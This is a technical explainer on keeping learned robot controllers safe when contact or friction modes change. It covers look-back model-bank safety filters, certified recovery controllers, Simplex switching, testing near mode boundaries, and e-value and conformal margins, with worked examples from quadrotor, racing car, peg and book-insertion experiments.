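
Hybrid proofs need a list of modes before the robot starts, and a fixed margin has to cover the worst expected conditions on every run. Two other approaches respond to a change after it happens. In one, the safety filter uses recent motion to identify which model now describes the machine. In the other, the learned controller runs unaltered until a simpler, trusted controller needs to take over. Both can avoid a large margin in normal conditions, but they have to react in time.

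### How the look-back filter chooses its models

Engineers have adapted controllers with banks of candidate models since at least the 1990s. In October 2026, AL-Sunni and colleagues turned the idea into a safety filter that looks back over the last few time steps. At each step, the filter:

1. calculates, for every model in the bank, the state that should have followed the previous state and command;
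2. compares these predictions with the measured state and records each model's squared error, weighted so that quantities in different units count comparably;
3. adds up each model's errors over the last W steps;
4. keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest total;
5. finds the permitted command closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies the CBF condition for every model it kept.

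Suppose three models have totals of 1.0, 1.3 and 4.0. With η = 0 the filter keeps only the first, with η = 0.5 it keeps the first two, and with η = 3 it keeps all three. Raising η therefore takes the filter from relying on the best-fitting model alone to being robust to every model in the bank, which leaves the fewest commands to choose from.

Using only the best-fitting model can be unsafe because several models may explain a few steps of motion almost equally well but disagree about what the next command will do to h. The guarantee depends on keeping a sufficiently pessimistic model. The designer doesn't know which model that is, so only a tolerance loose enough to keep every model in the bank is certain to keep it.

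Some adaptive filters instead assume the parameter is constant. They narrow its range as measurements accumulate and can't widen it again when a dry floor becomes wet. The look-back filter stops using measurements from the dry floor W steps after the change.

### A simulated quadrotor in changing wind

AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend through five gates between obstacles. A sideways wind reversed without warning at three heights, and an unknown payload added 30% to the quadrotor's mass. The bank contained 11,341 combinations of wind, drag and payload, and the filter looked back over five steps of 0.02 s each. The quadrotor flew from the same 26 random starting positions with every method.

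| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back, η = 0, 0.01 or 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CBF with the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High-order robust adaptive CBF | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive CBF | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance-observer CBF | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Robust CBF | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| CBF with a fixed model | 46% | 0 | 0 |

The robust filter's result is weak evidence about robust filtering in general. A quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways, and the look-back and adaptive filters had a safety condition that acted on tilt, while the robust filter had only a condition on total thrust. Under the robust filter, the quadrotor climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and never returned, which counted as safe. A fairer comparison would use the look-back filter with the whole bank of models, but even the largest tolerance tested kept only tens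 of them.

The adaptive filters were also at a disadvantage because they represented every change as an extra force, whereas a payload also reduces the acceleration that a given thrust produces. The look-back bank included this effect, so some of its advantage may come from better models rather than from looking back. Its lead over the best adaptive filter was only three runs. If two equally good filters had three failures between them, the same filter would have all three about a quarter of the time.

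All the adaptive filters' collisions followed moments when no command satisfied every condition. At those moments, the software passed on the original command, which did not avoid obstacles. The look-back filter has the same weakness, although it had no collisions in these runs.

A larger tolerance gave more clearance. In a further test that included randomly shifted gates, the median closest approach to an obstacle was 16.7 cm with η = 0, 21.0 cm with 0.01 and 26.7 cm with 0.05. In the main test, the larger tolerances also reduced the total change to the commands.

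The choice of parameters varied across the model bank mattered more than the number of models. With five models, the prediction error stayed high. Varying the payload as well, which brought the bank to 25 models, reduced the error, but adding further parameters helped little when the window was five steps or longer. Updating all 11,341 models took under a millisecond on a laptop processor.

### Wind, payload and tyres on hardware

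On a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, AL-Sunni and colleagues compared the look-back filter with the same filter using a fixed model. With a fan pushing the vehicle towards an obstacle, it crossed the safety limit in six of eight flights with the fixed model and in none with the look-back filter. The look-back filter also kept the vehicle safe with a mass swinging from a rope below it. The team then cut the rope in flight to change the dynamics abruptly. They could not repeat this test with the fixed model because the vehicle had already crossed the limit.

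Only the car tests involved friction. A small racing car selected the best of 10,000 tyre models, and its controller used that model to plan ahead. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, while a controller with a fixed model crashed in both cases. These tests show that the car could identify an unknown friction coefficient, but they don't test a sudden loss of grip, because the tyres stayed the same throughout each run.

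### How far the system travels before the filter responds

After a change, the window still contains old measurements. Suppose that the old and new models each predict perfectly in their own conditions and differ by d at every step. After n steps in the new conditions, the totals are

old model: n d², new model: (W − n) d².

With W = 5, the new model becomes the best fit after three steps, or 0.06 s in the quadrotor test. A tolerance of d² would keep it as a candidate after two steps, and a tolerance of 5d² would never drop it. A larger tolerance therefore shortens the delay but makes commands more cautious before the change. A shorter window also shortens the delay but is more sensitive to noise, since with W = 1 the ranking depends on a single measurement.

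For the box on the tray, the cost of a delay follows from the equations of motion. The tray accelerates at A = 3.92 m/s², and sliding friction accelerates the slipping box at B. If the controller takes a time T to notice the slip and then holds the tray's speed constant, the box slides back ½(A − B)T² during the delay. It is then (A − B)T slower than the tray and slides another (A − B)²T²/(2B) while it catches up. Together,

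total slide = ½ (A − B) T² × A/B.

| Sliding friction | Slide after a 0.1 s delay | Longest delay if there are 10 cm of room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 cm | 0.29 s |
| 0.15 | 3.3 cm | 0.17 s |
| 0.05 | 13.7 cm | 0.085 s |

With a sliding friction coefficient of 0.25, reacting within 0.1 s reduces the slide from 23 cm to about 1 cm. The box keeps sliding after the tray stops accelerating, so if there is 10 cm of room, the controller has to act before the box has slid the full 10 cm. On an oily tray with a coefficient of 0.05, even a 0.1 s reaction is too slow.

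Measurement error adds to the delay. If each position measurement can be wrong by up to 1 mm, two of them can differ by 2 mm without any slip. With a sliding friction coefficient of 0.25, the box takes 0.05 s to slide 2 mm.

### What a sticking box doesn't reveal

Wind and payload affect a quadrotor's motion at every step, so the filter can identify them well before a collision. Static friction is harder to identify because, while the box sticks at 3.92 m/s², models with static coefficients of 0.41 and 0.60 make the same prediction. The filter can only infer from recent motion that the coefficient is at least 0.40.

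This can make the look-back filter too cautious or too permissive. Suppose the designer forbids any slip and the lowest coefficient in the bank is 0.25. A filter that keeps all tied models limits the tray to 2.45 m/s². At that acceleration every model predicts sticking, so the filter never gets data that would justify a higher limit. A filter that picks a single model from the tie might pick 0.60 and allow 5.88 m/s².

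A slip only briefly distinguishes two models that differ only in static friction. Once the box slides, its motion depends on the sliding coefficient, so both models predict the same motion again. With W = 5, the step on which the slip began leaves the window after five more steps. A filter that uses only one best-fitting model could then return to the higher static coefficient and, once the box has stuck again, make it slip a second time. The designer can prevent this by storing the acceleration at which the last slip began for as long as the surface stays the same.

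### Learning the pieces and their boundaries

A bank needs candidates in advance. Learning the modes from scratch is harder, and *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake, 2023) shows when it is possible. In this setting, flat boundaries divide the states and commands into regions, each with its own linear equation plus a constant. The learner predicts the next state at every step without being told which region the system is in. Its regret is the sum of its squared errors relative to a predictor that knows the true equations and boundaries. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average error tends to zero.

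Without further assumptions, no learner can achieve this. Suppose the box slips above some acceleration between 3 and 5 m/s², and an opponent always tests the midpoint of the range that remains possible. The learner then can't predict whether the box will slip any better than chance. Ten tests narrow the range to 0.002 m/s², but the outcome at the next midpoint is just as hard to predict. For a problem of this kind, Block and colleagues prove that any learner's expected regret over T steps is at least T/2.

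Random noise prevents the opponent from aiming so precisely. The theory requires that, whatever has happened before,

probability of being within δ of any given flat boundary ≤ δ/σ,

where σ measures the amount of noise. Suppose the tray's acceleration varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². If the learner knows the slip limit to within 0.01 m/s², the chance that the next acceleration falls in the uncertain band is at most 8%. Once it knows the limit to within 0.001 m/s², the chance is at most 0.8%. Mistakes become rarer as the boundary estimate improves, although the system may still switch regions at every step.

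The algorithm works in blocks of time. After each block, it:

1. fits the best set of regions and equations to all the data so far;
2. matches the new regions to the old ones, merging any with nearly the same equation;
3. adjusts its boundaries gradually, so that one new fit can't change its predictions too much;
4. uses the result to predict throughout the next block.

Finding the best fit is intractable in the worst case, so the theory assumes a solver that finds it, while engineers use approximate methods. The theorem also assumes bounded states, well-behaved noise and regions whose equations differ by some minimum amount. Under these conditions, regret grows more slowly than T, and its bound grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the number of state variables.

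The algorithm also recovers the equations themselves in regions that the system visits often enough:

squared parameter error ≤ constant × √T / number of visits.

If a region receives a fixed share of the visits, 100 times as much data reduces this bound by a factor of 10. A rare mode may never get enough visits, and it could be the dangerous one.

A small average error isn't enough for safety, because a single wrong prediction can make the box fall. The noise can also exceed the safety margin. With a static friction coefficient of 0.41, the slip limit is 4.02 m/s², and a tray commanded to 3.92 m/s² with this much noise would exceed it on about 16% of tries. A designer should therefore collect such data in simulation, or with a load that can safely fall.

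Block and colleagues extend the result to predicting several steps ahead. They make the strong assumption that a single Lyapunov function shows that no region's equation amplifies errors. This assumption separates the difficulty of switching from that of ordinary instability, but many robots don't satisfy it.

### Adapting to friction without a model

Extremum seeking adapts a command without a model or a list of modes. It makes the command oscillate and watches a single number J, such as an object's distance from its goal. In Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, the command is

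u = √(αω) cos(ωt + kJ),

where ω is the frequency and α and k are constants. When the motion increases J, the angle inside the cosine advances faster and that half of the oscillation ends sooner. When the motion reduces J, that half lasts longer. If the command moves the object at a speed b u, the average motion is therefore downhill:

average speed = −½ k α b² × slope of J.

The factor b² makes extremum seeking useful when the direction of a command's effect is unknown. In the earlier example of a box that a push could turn either way, it would try both directions and have the same average effect for b = 1 and b = −1. It has no effect when b = 0, and its oscillation needs room, so it couldn't keep a box within its limit if the box were already one step away from it.

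Saxena and colleagues combined extremum seeking with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The learned controller moves a simulated arm to a block, and extremum seeking takes over when the arm touches it. Training used a friction coefficient of 1.0, and the test table had patches with coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The learned controller alone lost contact with the block on the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone failed to find a useful direction to push and sent the block off the table. The combination brought the block to its goal, and also followed a goal moving in a small circle. These results are from example runs, and the paper reports no success rates.

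They also prove a bound on the time needed to push the block to its goal:

time ≤ distance to goal / (½kα − M − goal speed),

where M bounds the effect of friction on the block's average speed. With 0.3 m to go, ½kα = 0.2 m/s, M = 0.05 m/s and a goal moving at 0.01 m/s, the bound is 2.1 s. The proof needs a sufficiently high frequency, but the command's size grows as √ω, and a real arm has a speed limit. It also assumes that the commands keep moving the block after first contact. A gripper that only pushes can lose the block on the backward half of an oscillation, and Saxena and colleagues leave switching back to the learned controller to future work.

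### Certify the recovery controller instead

A designer who can't model how the learned controller behaves near the limits may still have a slower controller that is well understood. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) certify the slower one and let the learned one run without a filter.

The recovery controller follows a safe reference path. Around this path the designer constructs a recovery tube with three properties:

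- Every state in the tube is safe.
- The recovery controller's commands stay within the motors' limits throughout the tube.
- Under the recovery controller, nearby motions approach each other at a rate of at least γ.

Let L be the distance from the reference path, in a suitable measure that can combine position and speed, and let r be the tube's radius. If the recovery controller takes over at time τ with L no greater than r, then

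L(t) ≤ L(τ) exp(−γ(t − τ)).

The distance shrinks from the start, so the system can't leave the tube. The theorem doesn't require the learned controller to shrink the distance; that controller only has to hand over before the system leaves the tube.

The guarantee also covers a bounded disturbance. If disturbances and model errors can increase L at a rate of at most D, then

L′ ≤ −γL + D.

At the edge of the tube, the right-hand side is −γr + D, so the system stays inside if D ≤ γr. For example, if r = 0.4 m and γ = 0.5 per second, the system stays inside for any D up to 0.2 m/s. If D is 0.1 m/s, the distance settles to 0.2 m or less.

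The monitor can switch to the recovery controller at any time before the state first leaves the tube. It predicts the learned controller's path and picks a switching time by weighing the distance from the reference, the benefit of recovery and how abruptly the commands would change. A poor choice can make the handover rougher, but not unsafe. The monitor also keeps checking the measured state to guard against bad predictions.

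This check uses an energy, ½L², and a bound on its second derivative. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the present energy is 0.3 and rising at 0.5 per second, and its second derivative is at most 2 per second squared. After a time t, the energy is at most

0.3 + 0.5t + t²,

which stays below 0.5 for 0.26 s. If the next check is 0.1 s away, the learned controller can continue.

### Recoveries by a quadrotor and a racing car

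Berrueta and colleagues first simulated a quadrotor flying past an obstacle of uncertain size. The fast plan assumed a radius of 0.30 m. The true obstacle measured between 0.66 and 0.80 m from its centre along each axis, and the recovery path allowed for 0.80 m. All three methods flew the same 20 trials:

| Method | Successes | Average time to goal | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 0 of 20 | – | – |
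| Backup CBF | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 23 cm |
| Recoverability | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 15 cm |

The standard CBF failed because its safe set also assumed the 0.30 m obstacle, so it kept the quadrotor away from the wrong shape. Comparing recoverability with the backup CBF is more informative, because both methods used the same fast and recovery controllers and the 0.80 m limit. The backup CBF blended the two controllers' commands, while recoverability used the fast controller alone until it switched to the recovery controller. This shortened the flight by 22.5% but left less clearance.

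In seven trials, the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and an immediate switch recovered it every time. Some wind gusts exceeded the disturbance that the theorem allows, so the guarantee did not apply during them, though the quadrotor still stayed in its tube. The certified rate of 0.14 per second was also slow, enough to halve the distance only every 5 s.

The hardware test used a full-scale IndyNXT racing car on a wet track at up to 20 m/s. One planner followed an aggressive line and the other a conservative one. The monitor measured the car's sideways distance from the conservative line and how fast that distance was changing. Its tube allowed a distance of up to 1.41 m or a rate of up to 0.82 m/s, with lower limits when both were nonzero.

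In one corner, the monitor predicted that the car would cross its switching threshold in 1.68 s and scheduled the switch for 0.75 s. The sideways distance and its rate peaked below 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, then fell. The car made eight such recoveries in 30 minutes. The median sum of the two measurements was 0.38 before the switches and 0.04 after recovery.

This shows that the monitor and the handover work in real time on a fast, heavy machine. It is weaker evidence about the edge of the tube, because the energy stayed below half its limit in the corner described above, and no comparison run without recoveries showed what the aggressive line would have done. The car also used simplified calculations, and the results give neither its recovery rate γ nor the disturbance it faced, so a reader can't check the condition D ≤ γr. The theorem covers one switch to recovery. The car made eight, so it had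 to return to the aggressive line between them, and Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified condition for returning to future work.

### Recovery also has to cope with contact

The theorem assumes that each controller produces continuously differentiable dynamics and that the state doesn't jump at the handover. Before the handover, an impact could increase the energy instantly, so the monitor's bound on the energy's second derivative would fail. After the handover, the recovery motion must not cross a mode boundary where the equations change abruptly.

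Even the simple recovery on the tray breaks this rule. When the tray holds its speed, friction accelerates the slipping box at 2.45 m/s² until it catches up, and then the friction force drops to zero. The equations aren't smooth at that moment, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the recovery works. The designer can calculate the condition for it directly:

distance already slid + (relative speed)² / (2 × 2.45) ≤ 10 cm.

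For more complicated contacts, the designer could confine recovery to one contact mode, or prove the recovery controller safe with a hybrid certificate.

The recovery controller must also work after the change that made it necessary. If sliding friction falls to 0.15, the 2.45 in this condition becomes 1.47, and a monitor that still uses 2.45 can switch to recovery too late. Certifying only the recovery controller limits the modelling to that controller, but the designer still needs an uncertainty set for it. A cautious recovery, such as slowing down while a foot is firmly planted, usually stays further from the mode boundaries than the learned controller does.

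### Older backup designs

The Simplex architecture, also from the 1990s, paired an unproven high-performance controller with a proven backup. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) derive the rule for switching between the two from a function h that proves the backup safe. They designed the rule for a neural network that regulates voltage in a microgrid, a small local power network.

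The rule predicts h at the end of the next control period and subtracts the largest possible error. If h is 0.10 and falling at 0.5 per second, and its second derivative is at most 4 in size, then after 0.1 s

h ≥ 0.10 − 0.05 − ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.03.

The network is allowed to stay in control. If h were 0.06, the bound would be −0.01 and the backup would take over. The backup also takes over if the system could leave the range of states in which the error bound holds. Like the recovery monitor, the rule relies on bounded derivatives, so it can't cover an impact within the control period.

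| Design | Main check while running | Action near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a barrier certificate | Lower bound on h after the next period | Switches to the backup, and can switch back |
| Backup CBF | Simulation of the backup controller from the present state | Blends the two controllers' commands |
| Recoverability | Distance from the recovery path | Switches to recovery once |

A backup CBF has to simulate the backup controller at every step, and a longer simulation lets it accept more states. In a two-variable example, Berrueta and colleagues built a recovery tube that covered 83% of the largest possible safe set. The backup CBF's safe set was smaller than the tube with a 1.25 s simulation and reached the same size at about 2.3 s. Checking the tube required only a formula, but building it required an optimization beforehand.

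In Damare and colleagues' design, the network resumes control only if h is large enough to last several control periods at its present rate of change and the state is well inside its allowed range. If h is changing at 0.05 per second, a margin of ten 0.1 s periods requires h to be at least 0.05. This rule is a heuristic to prevent rapid switching. It doesn't need a safety proof, because the forward rule still hands control to the backup before the system leaves the states from which the backup can recover.

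## Test the controller near the mode boundaries

Margins, hybrid proofs and recovery rules all depend on a model of where the contact mode changes. Tests can reveal errors in that model, but only if some of them fall close to the boundary or beyond it. A good plan starts from the boundaries that the designer has already calculated, and then:

1. tests every mode and both sides of every boundary;
2. varies parameters together as well as one at a time;
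3. records the contact mode and the distance to the boundary in each run, as well as success or failure;
4. repeats the tests with an abrupt change partway through the run;
5. adds random tests from the conditions of actual use, to estimate the failure rate.

For the box on the tray, with a commanded acceleration of 3.92 m/s² and a sliding friction of 0.25, four of the tests would be:

| Test | Mode | Furthest slide |
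|---|---|---|
| Static friction 0.41 throughout | Sticks | 0 |
| Static friction 0.39 throughout | Slides | 23 cm back |
| Static friction 0.43, tray accelerates and brakes 10% too hard | Slides | 28 cm back |
| Static friction drops from 0.50 to 0.39 as braking starts | Slides | 30 cm forward |

In the third test, neither change alone would cause a slip. The fourth test is worse than low friction from the start, and the box slides in the opposite direction. The box is moving at 1.98 m/s when the tray begins to brake, and it needs 80 cm to stop, while the tray needs 50 cm. A designer who tested only constant friction might put all the spare room behind the box.

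Recording the mode matters because runs at friction values of 0.41 and 0.60 both count as successes, although the first has a margin of only 0.01. Scores alone, such as those in the RobustRLlib benchmark, can't show which failures began with a slip.

### Why random tests miss narrow failures

Suppose static friction is equally likely to take any value from 0.395 to 0.645. The box slips below 0.40, which is 2% of the range. The probability that n random tests all miss this strip is

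0.98ⁿ.

If the controller fails on an interval covering 2% of the range, the chance that 50 random tests all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. It takes 149 random tests to have a 95% chance of at least one hit, since 0.98ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Fifty evenly spaced tests, one in the middle of each fiftieth of the range, would be certain to include a failure, but the same spacing with four parameters would take 50⁴ = 6.25 million tests. A designer who has already calculated the boundary can check it with two tests, one on each side, at 0.399 and 0.401.

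If all n random tests succeed, the true failure rate may still not be zero. A controller with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 successes, the bound is 1%.

This bound holds only for the distribution the tests came from. If all 300 tests used clean trays, but 5% of the trays in use are dusty enough for the box to slip, the failure rate in use is at least 5%. More tests on clean trays would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to dusty trays.

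### Searches aimed at the boundary

A search uses earlier results to choose the next test. If the box slides at a friction of 0.30 and sticks at 0.50, eight rounds of bisection locate the boundary to within 0.001. With several parameters, an optimizer can look for the combination that leaves the least spare friction or the smallest gap. It needs a measure like these because a record of successes alone doesn't show which direction to search.

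Such searches are good at finding failures but can't prove that none exist. Bisection needs one success and one failure to start from, so it can miss a narrow band of failures if the controller works at both ends of the range. An optimizer can settle on a combination that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because its tests are not independent draws from the conditions of use.

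A search concentrates on difficult cases, so the share of its tests that fail isn't the failure rate in use. The designer can correct for this by sampling at random within a known strip along the boundary, then multiplying the share of failures by the strip's share of real conditions. If the strip covers 2% of real conditions and 10 of 20 tests in it fail, it contributes about 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% to the overall failure rate. Sampling at random from all real conditions would take about 1,000 tests to find ten such failures.

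### A sweep over friction, stiffness, pose and noise

In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) tested a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a hole tilted by 17°. The learned controller chooses small corrections to the arm's path, the speed of insertion and the gain, which affects how stiffly the arm holds its path. It is given the limit on the force along the peg, but not the friction coefficient. A run succeeds only if the peg goes in fully and the force stays within the limit throughout.

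Under training conditions, with friction coefficients from 0.60 to 1.10, the learned controller succeeded in 85.8% of runs, and a conventional controller with a fixed gain in 50.1%. In the harder runs, with friction of at least 0.85 and a force limit of at most 7.5 N, the figures were 72.3% and 19.3%. He and Deng then changed the conditions:

| Condition | Learned controller | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|
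| Friction 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Friction 1.25 | 14.9% | 0 |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% | 34.6% |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| Twice the variation in the hole's pose | 84.6% | 32.6% |
| Sensor noise | 94.4% | 34.6% |
| All changes together | 0 | 0 |

Success stayed above 72% across the training range of friction, then collapsed at 1.25, only 14% above the top of that range. He and Deng explain that the controller responds to high friction by slowing down instead of pushing harder, and that this stops working at 1.25. They report only one value above the training range, so we can't tell from the sweep whether success drops abruptly or declines steeply but continuously.

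None of the 1,440 runs in the combined test succeeded, which is worse than the separate tests would suggest. If high friction, stiff contact, pose variation and noise acted independently, multiplying the success rates for each would give about 4%, or some 55 successes.

He and Deng also recorded force separately from completion, which helped to explain another collapse in the success rate. With a force limit of 5.5 N, below the training range, most runs still put the peg in, but none did so within the limit, so the success rate fell to zero.

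A designer should repeat such a sweep for several trained controllers, because success under the harder training conditions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across five training runs. The sweep also leaves out two parts of the test plan, since friction stayed constant during each run and the results don't separate sticking from sliding.

### Book insertion in simulation and on hardware

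*Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (Liu, Patamia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts a book into a gap on a shelf. A conventional controller guides the book, while a neural network adds small corrections and decides when to let go. In simulation, the combination succeeded in 98.5% of runs and the conventional controller alone in 37.9%. On hardware, the combination succeeded in 19 of 30 trials (63.3%) and the conventional controller alone in 8 of 30.

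The difference between 98.5% and 63.3% doesn't measure the simulator's error, because several things changed at once:

- The simulated arm was a Franka Panda with 60 commands per second. The real one was an xArm7 with 20.
- The neighbouring books were fixed in simulation. Real books shift and rotate when touched, which can narrow the gap during an attempt.
- Every simulated gap had 3.84 mm of clearance. The hardware trials mixed loose, medium and tight gaps, without a measured clearance, and success was 90%, 70% and 30% respectively.
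- The simulator applied numerical limits to the book's final position and angle. On hardware, the team judged from the physical outcome whether the robot had released and seated the book.

Thirty trials also leave a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 44% to 80%. The hardware comparison of the two controllers is more reliable, because both ran under the same 30 conditions. Their outcomes differed in 15, and the version with the network did better in 13 of those. Two equally good controllers would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time.

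A separate simulated sweep found the region that most needs testing:

| Clearance | Success with the network |
|---|---|
| 4 to 5 mm | About 98% |
| 3 mm | 93.3% |
| 2 mm | 54.4% |
| 1 mm | 9.4% |

Equal numbers of tests at clearances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm would give an average success rate of about 71%, which is far from the rate at any of those clearances. Errors in the starting position mattered much less, as increasing them to 1.5 times the training range reduced success from 91.4% to 87.2%. Further tests would therefore be most useful between 1 and 3 mm, especially with neighbouring books that can move.

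### Certify a margin with e-values

Tests before use can't cover every condition, so some methods keep testing the margin while the robot runs. Trakas and colleagues do this with a running score called an e-value. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data, and its expected value is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. The hypothesis here is that the margin is too small, meaning that every step has at least a 10% chance of exceeding it.

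With their factors of 1.05 for a step within the margin and 0.55 for a step beyond it, a risk of exactly 10% gives an average factor of

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average. If the risk is 2%, the average factor is 1.04, and the score typically reaches 20 after about 84 steps. Each step beyond the margin cancels about 12 steps within it.

The 5% limit on the chance of reaching 20 covers the whole run, so the controller can check the score after every step without increasing the chance of a false certificate. If the controller repeated an ordinary significance test after every step, the test's error rate would rise above its stated level.

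A certificate shows only that the risk was low at some time during the test. To use the margin later, the method assumes that

risk now ≤ risk then + Lₓ × change in state + Lᵤ × change in command + Δ,

where Lₓ and Lᵤ are known constants and Δ bounds the effect of a change in the distribution of disturbances. In one of the paper's settings, the certificate requires a risk below 20% and the controller accepts a risk of up to 30%, which leaves a buffer of 10 percentage points. If the distribution can drift by 0.05 points per step, drift alone uses up the buffer in 200 steps. At 0.5 points per step, it takes only 20 steps, which leaves hardly any time to use a certificate.

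Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze at both drift rates. With the slower drift, the average margin was 62% of the large fallback margin. With the faster drift, the filter used the fallback margin almost all the time, so the certificates brought no benefit.

A sudden mode change can replace the whole distribution in one step. A valid Δ could then be as large as 1, and the filter would have to keep the fallback margin permanently. A smaller Δ could allow a smaller margin, but the guarantee would not cover the mode change. The state and command terms have the same problem, because a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. These conclusions follow from the method's assumptions rather than from experiments, since the simulations involved no contact. In the paper's maze simulations, when the filter ignored all possible increases in risk, the risk exceeded 30% at some point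 in 5.5% of runs with slow drift and 12% of runs with fast drift.

Even a valid certificate with these settings gives weak protection over a whole run, because a 30% risk at each step is high. In a similar setting, the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 s in the maze. Every simulated run with the full allowance for increases in risk still reached the goal without a collision.

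### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction sets a margin from a sample of past prediction errors. With n errors and an acceptable failure probability α, the margin is the error in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

when the errors are in order from smallest to largest. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, it is the 95th. The argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the margin. The method needs no model of the errors and works with any predictor, including a neural network.

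The 95% coverage is an average over all conditions, which can hide a dangerous mode. Suppose a robot makes 950 moves in free space with errors below 1 mm and 49 moves in contact with errors of about 5 mm. With α = 0.05, the margin is the 950th smallest error, which is below 1 mm. It covers all the free moves and none of the moves in contact.

*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) adapts uncertainty calibration to contact. The method divides possible positions into regions such as free space, walls and corners, and excludes impossible positions, like those inside a wall, from its predictions. In simulations of a marble in a labyrinth and a peg entering a hole, it met the required coverage both in and out of contact and raised task success by up to 30 percentage points over the best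 alternative.

The method needs exchangeable data, a known map of these regions and exact knowledge of the current state. Its guarantee covers only one step. The regions depend only on position, so a box that sticks to a surface and one that slides on it can be in the same region. The designer would need to calibrate the two cases separately.

Other methods update the margin while the robot runs. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) calculates a disturbance bound for a robust CBF filter from a sliding window of recent data. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α if the data in the window are exchangeable. It always holds if the designer instead knows how fast the disturbance can change. After a sudden slip, the window contains data from two modes, so the data are no longer exchangeable.

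Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, give a long-run guarantee for a model that adapts during use. Trakas and colleagues compared their own method with a version of quantile tracking from that work. Quantile tracking raises the margin after each error beyond it and lowers it slightly after each error within it. They also tested adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the percentile that it takes from recent errors. In 200 maze runs per method, the results were:

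| Method | Average margin, as a share of the fallback | Steps that violated the CBF condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, least cautious version | 52% | 7.4% | 0 |

Quantile tracking and e-values gave similar margins and almost the same travel time, about 51 s, compared with 54 s for the fallback. The methods differ mainly in their guarantees. The two adaptive methods aim for an average failure rate over a long run, so a safe period can offset a dangerous one. The e-value method limits the risk at every step, but it needs a known fallback and a valid bound on how quickly the risk can grow.

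The adaptive methods can also respond slowly to a mode change. With the maze settings, quantile tracking raises its margin by 1.4% of the fallback after each error that exceeds the margin. Raising the margin from half the fallback to the full fallback would take 36 such errors in a row, or 7.2 s.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that a shift in conditions can invalidate calibrated conformal regions, so it enlarges them to cover a difference between the expected and actual distributions. This helps if the shift has a useful bound. For a new contact mode, the designer needs data from that mode or a margin that already covers it.

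### Signs that a margin is failing

*Performance stays the same until it collapses.* On the tray, the length of the slide gives no warning, but spare friction does, because it falls steadily towards zero. In He and Deng's sweep, the peg went in on nearly every run across most of the training range, but the task generally took longer as friction increased. Measures such as time, effort and clearance can therefore show that the margin is shrinking while the success rate is still high.

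*The safety filter becomes infeasible.* If no permitted command satisfies the safety condition, the software may let the original command through. This happened before the adaptive filters' collisions in AL-Sunni and colleagues' quadrotor tests. The designer should record every infeasible step and treat it as a failure of the margin, even if the run ends safely.

When the box starts to slip, the error in its predicted acceleration jumps from zero to 1.47 m/s², but the error in its predicted position takes 0.05 s to reach 2 mm. An accelerometer on the box could therefore detect the slip sooner than a camera. The monitor should check each new error as well as the average, because one large error hardly changes an average over hundreds of steps. After a jump, the controller should stop relying on certificates and calibration data from the old mode and return to a fallback that covers the new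 one.
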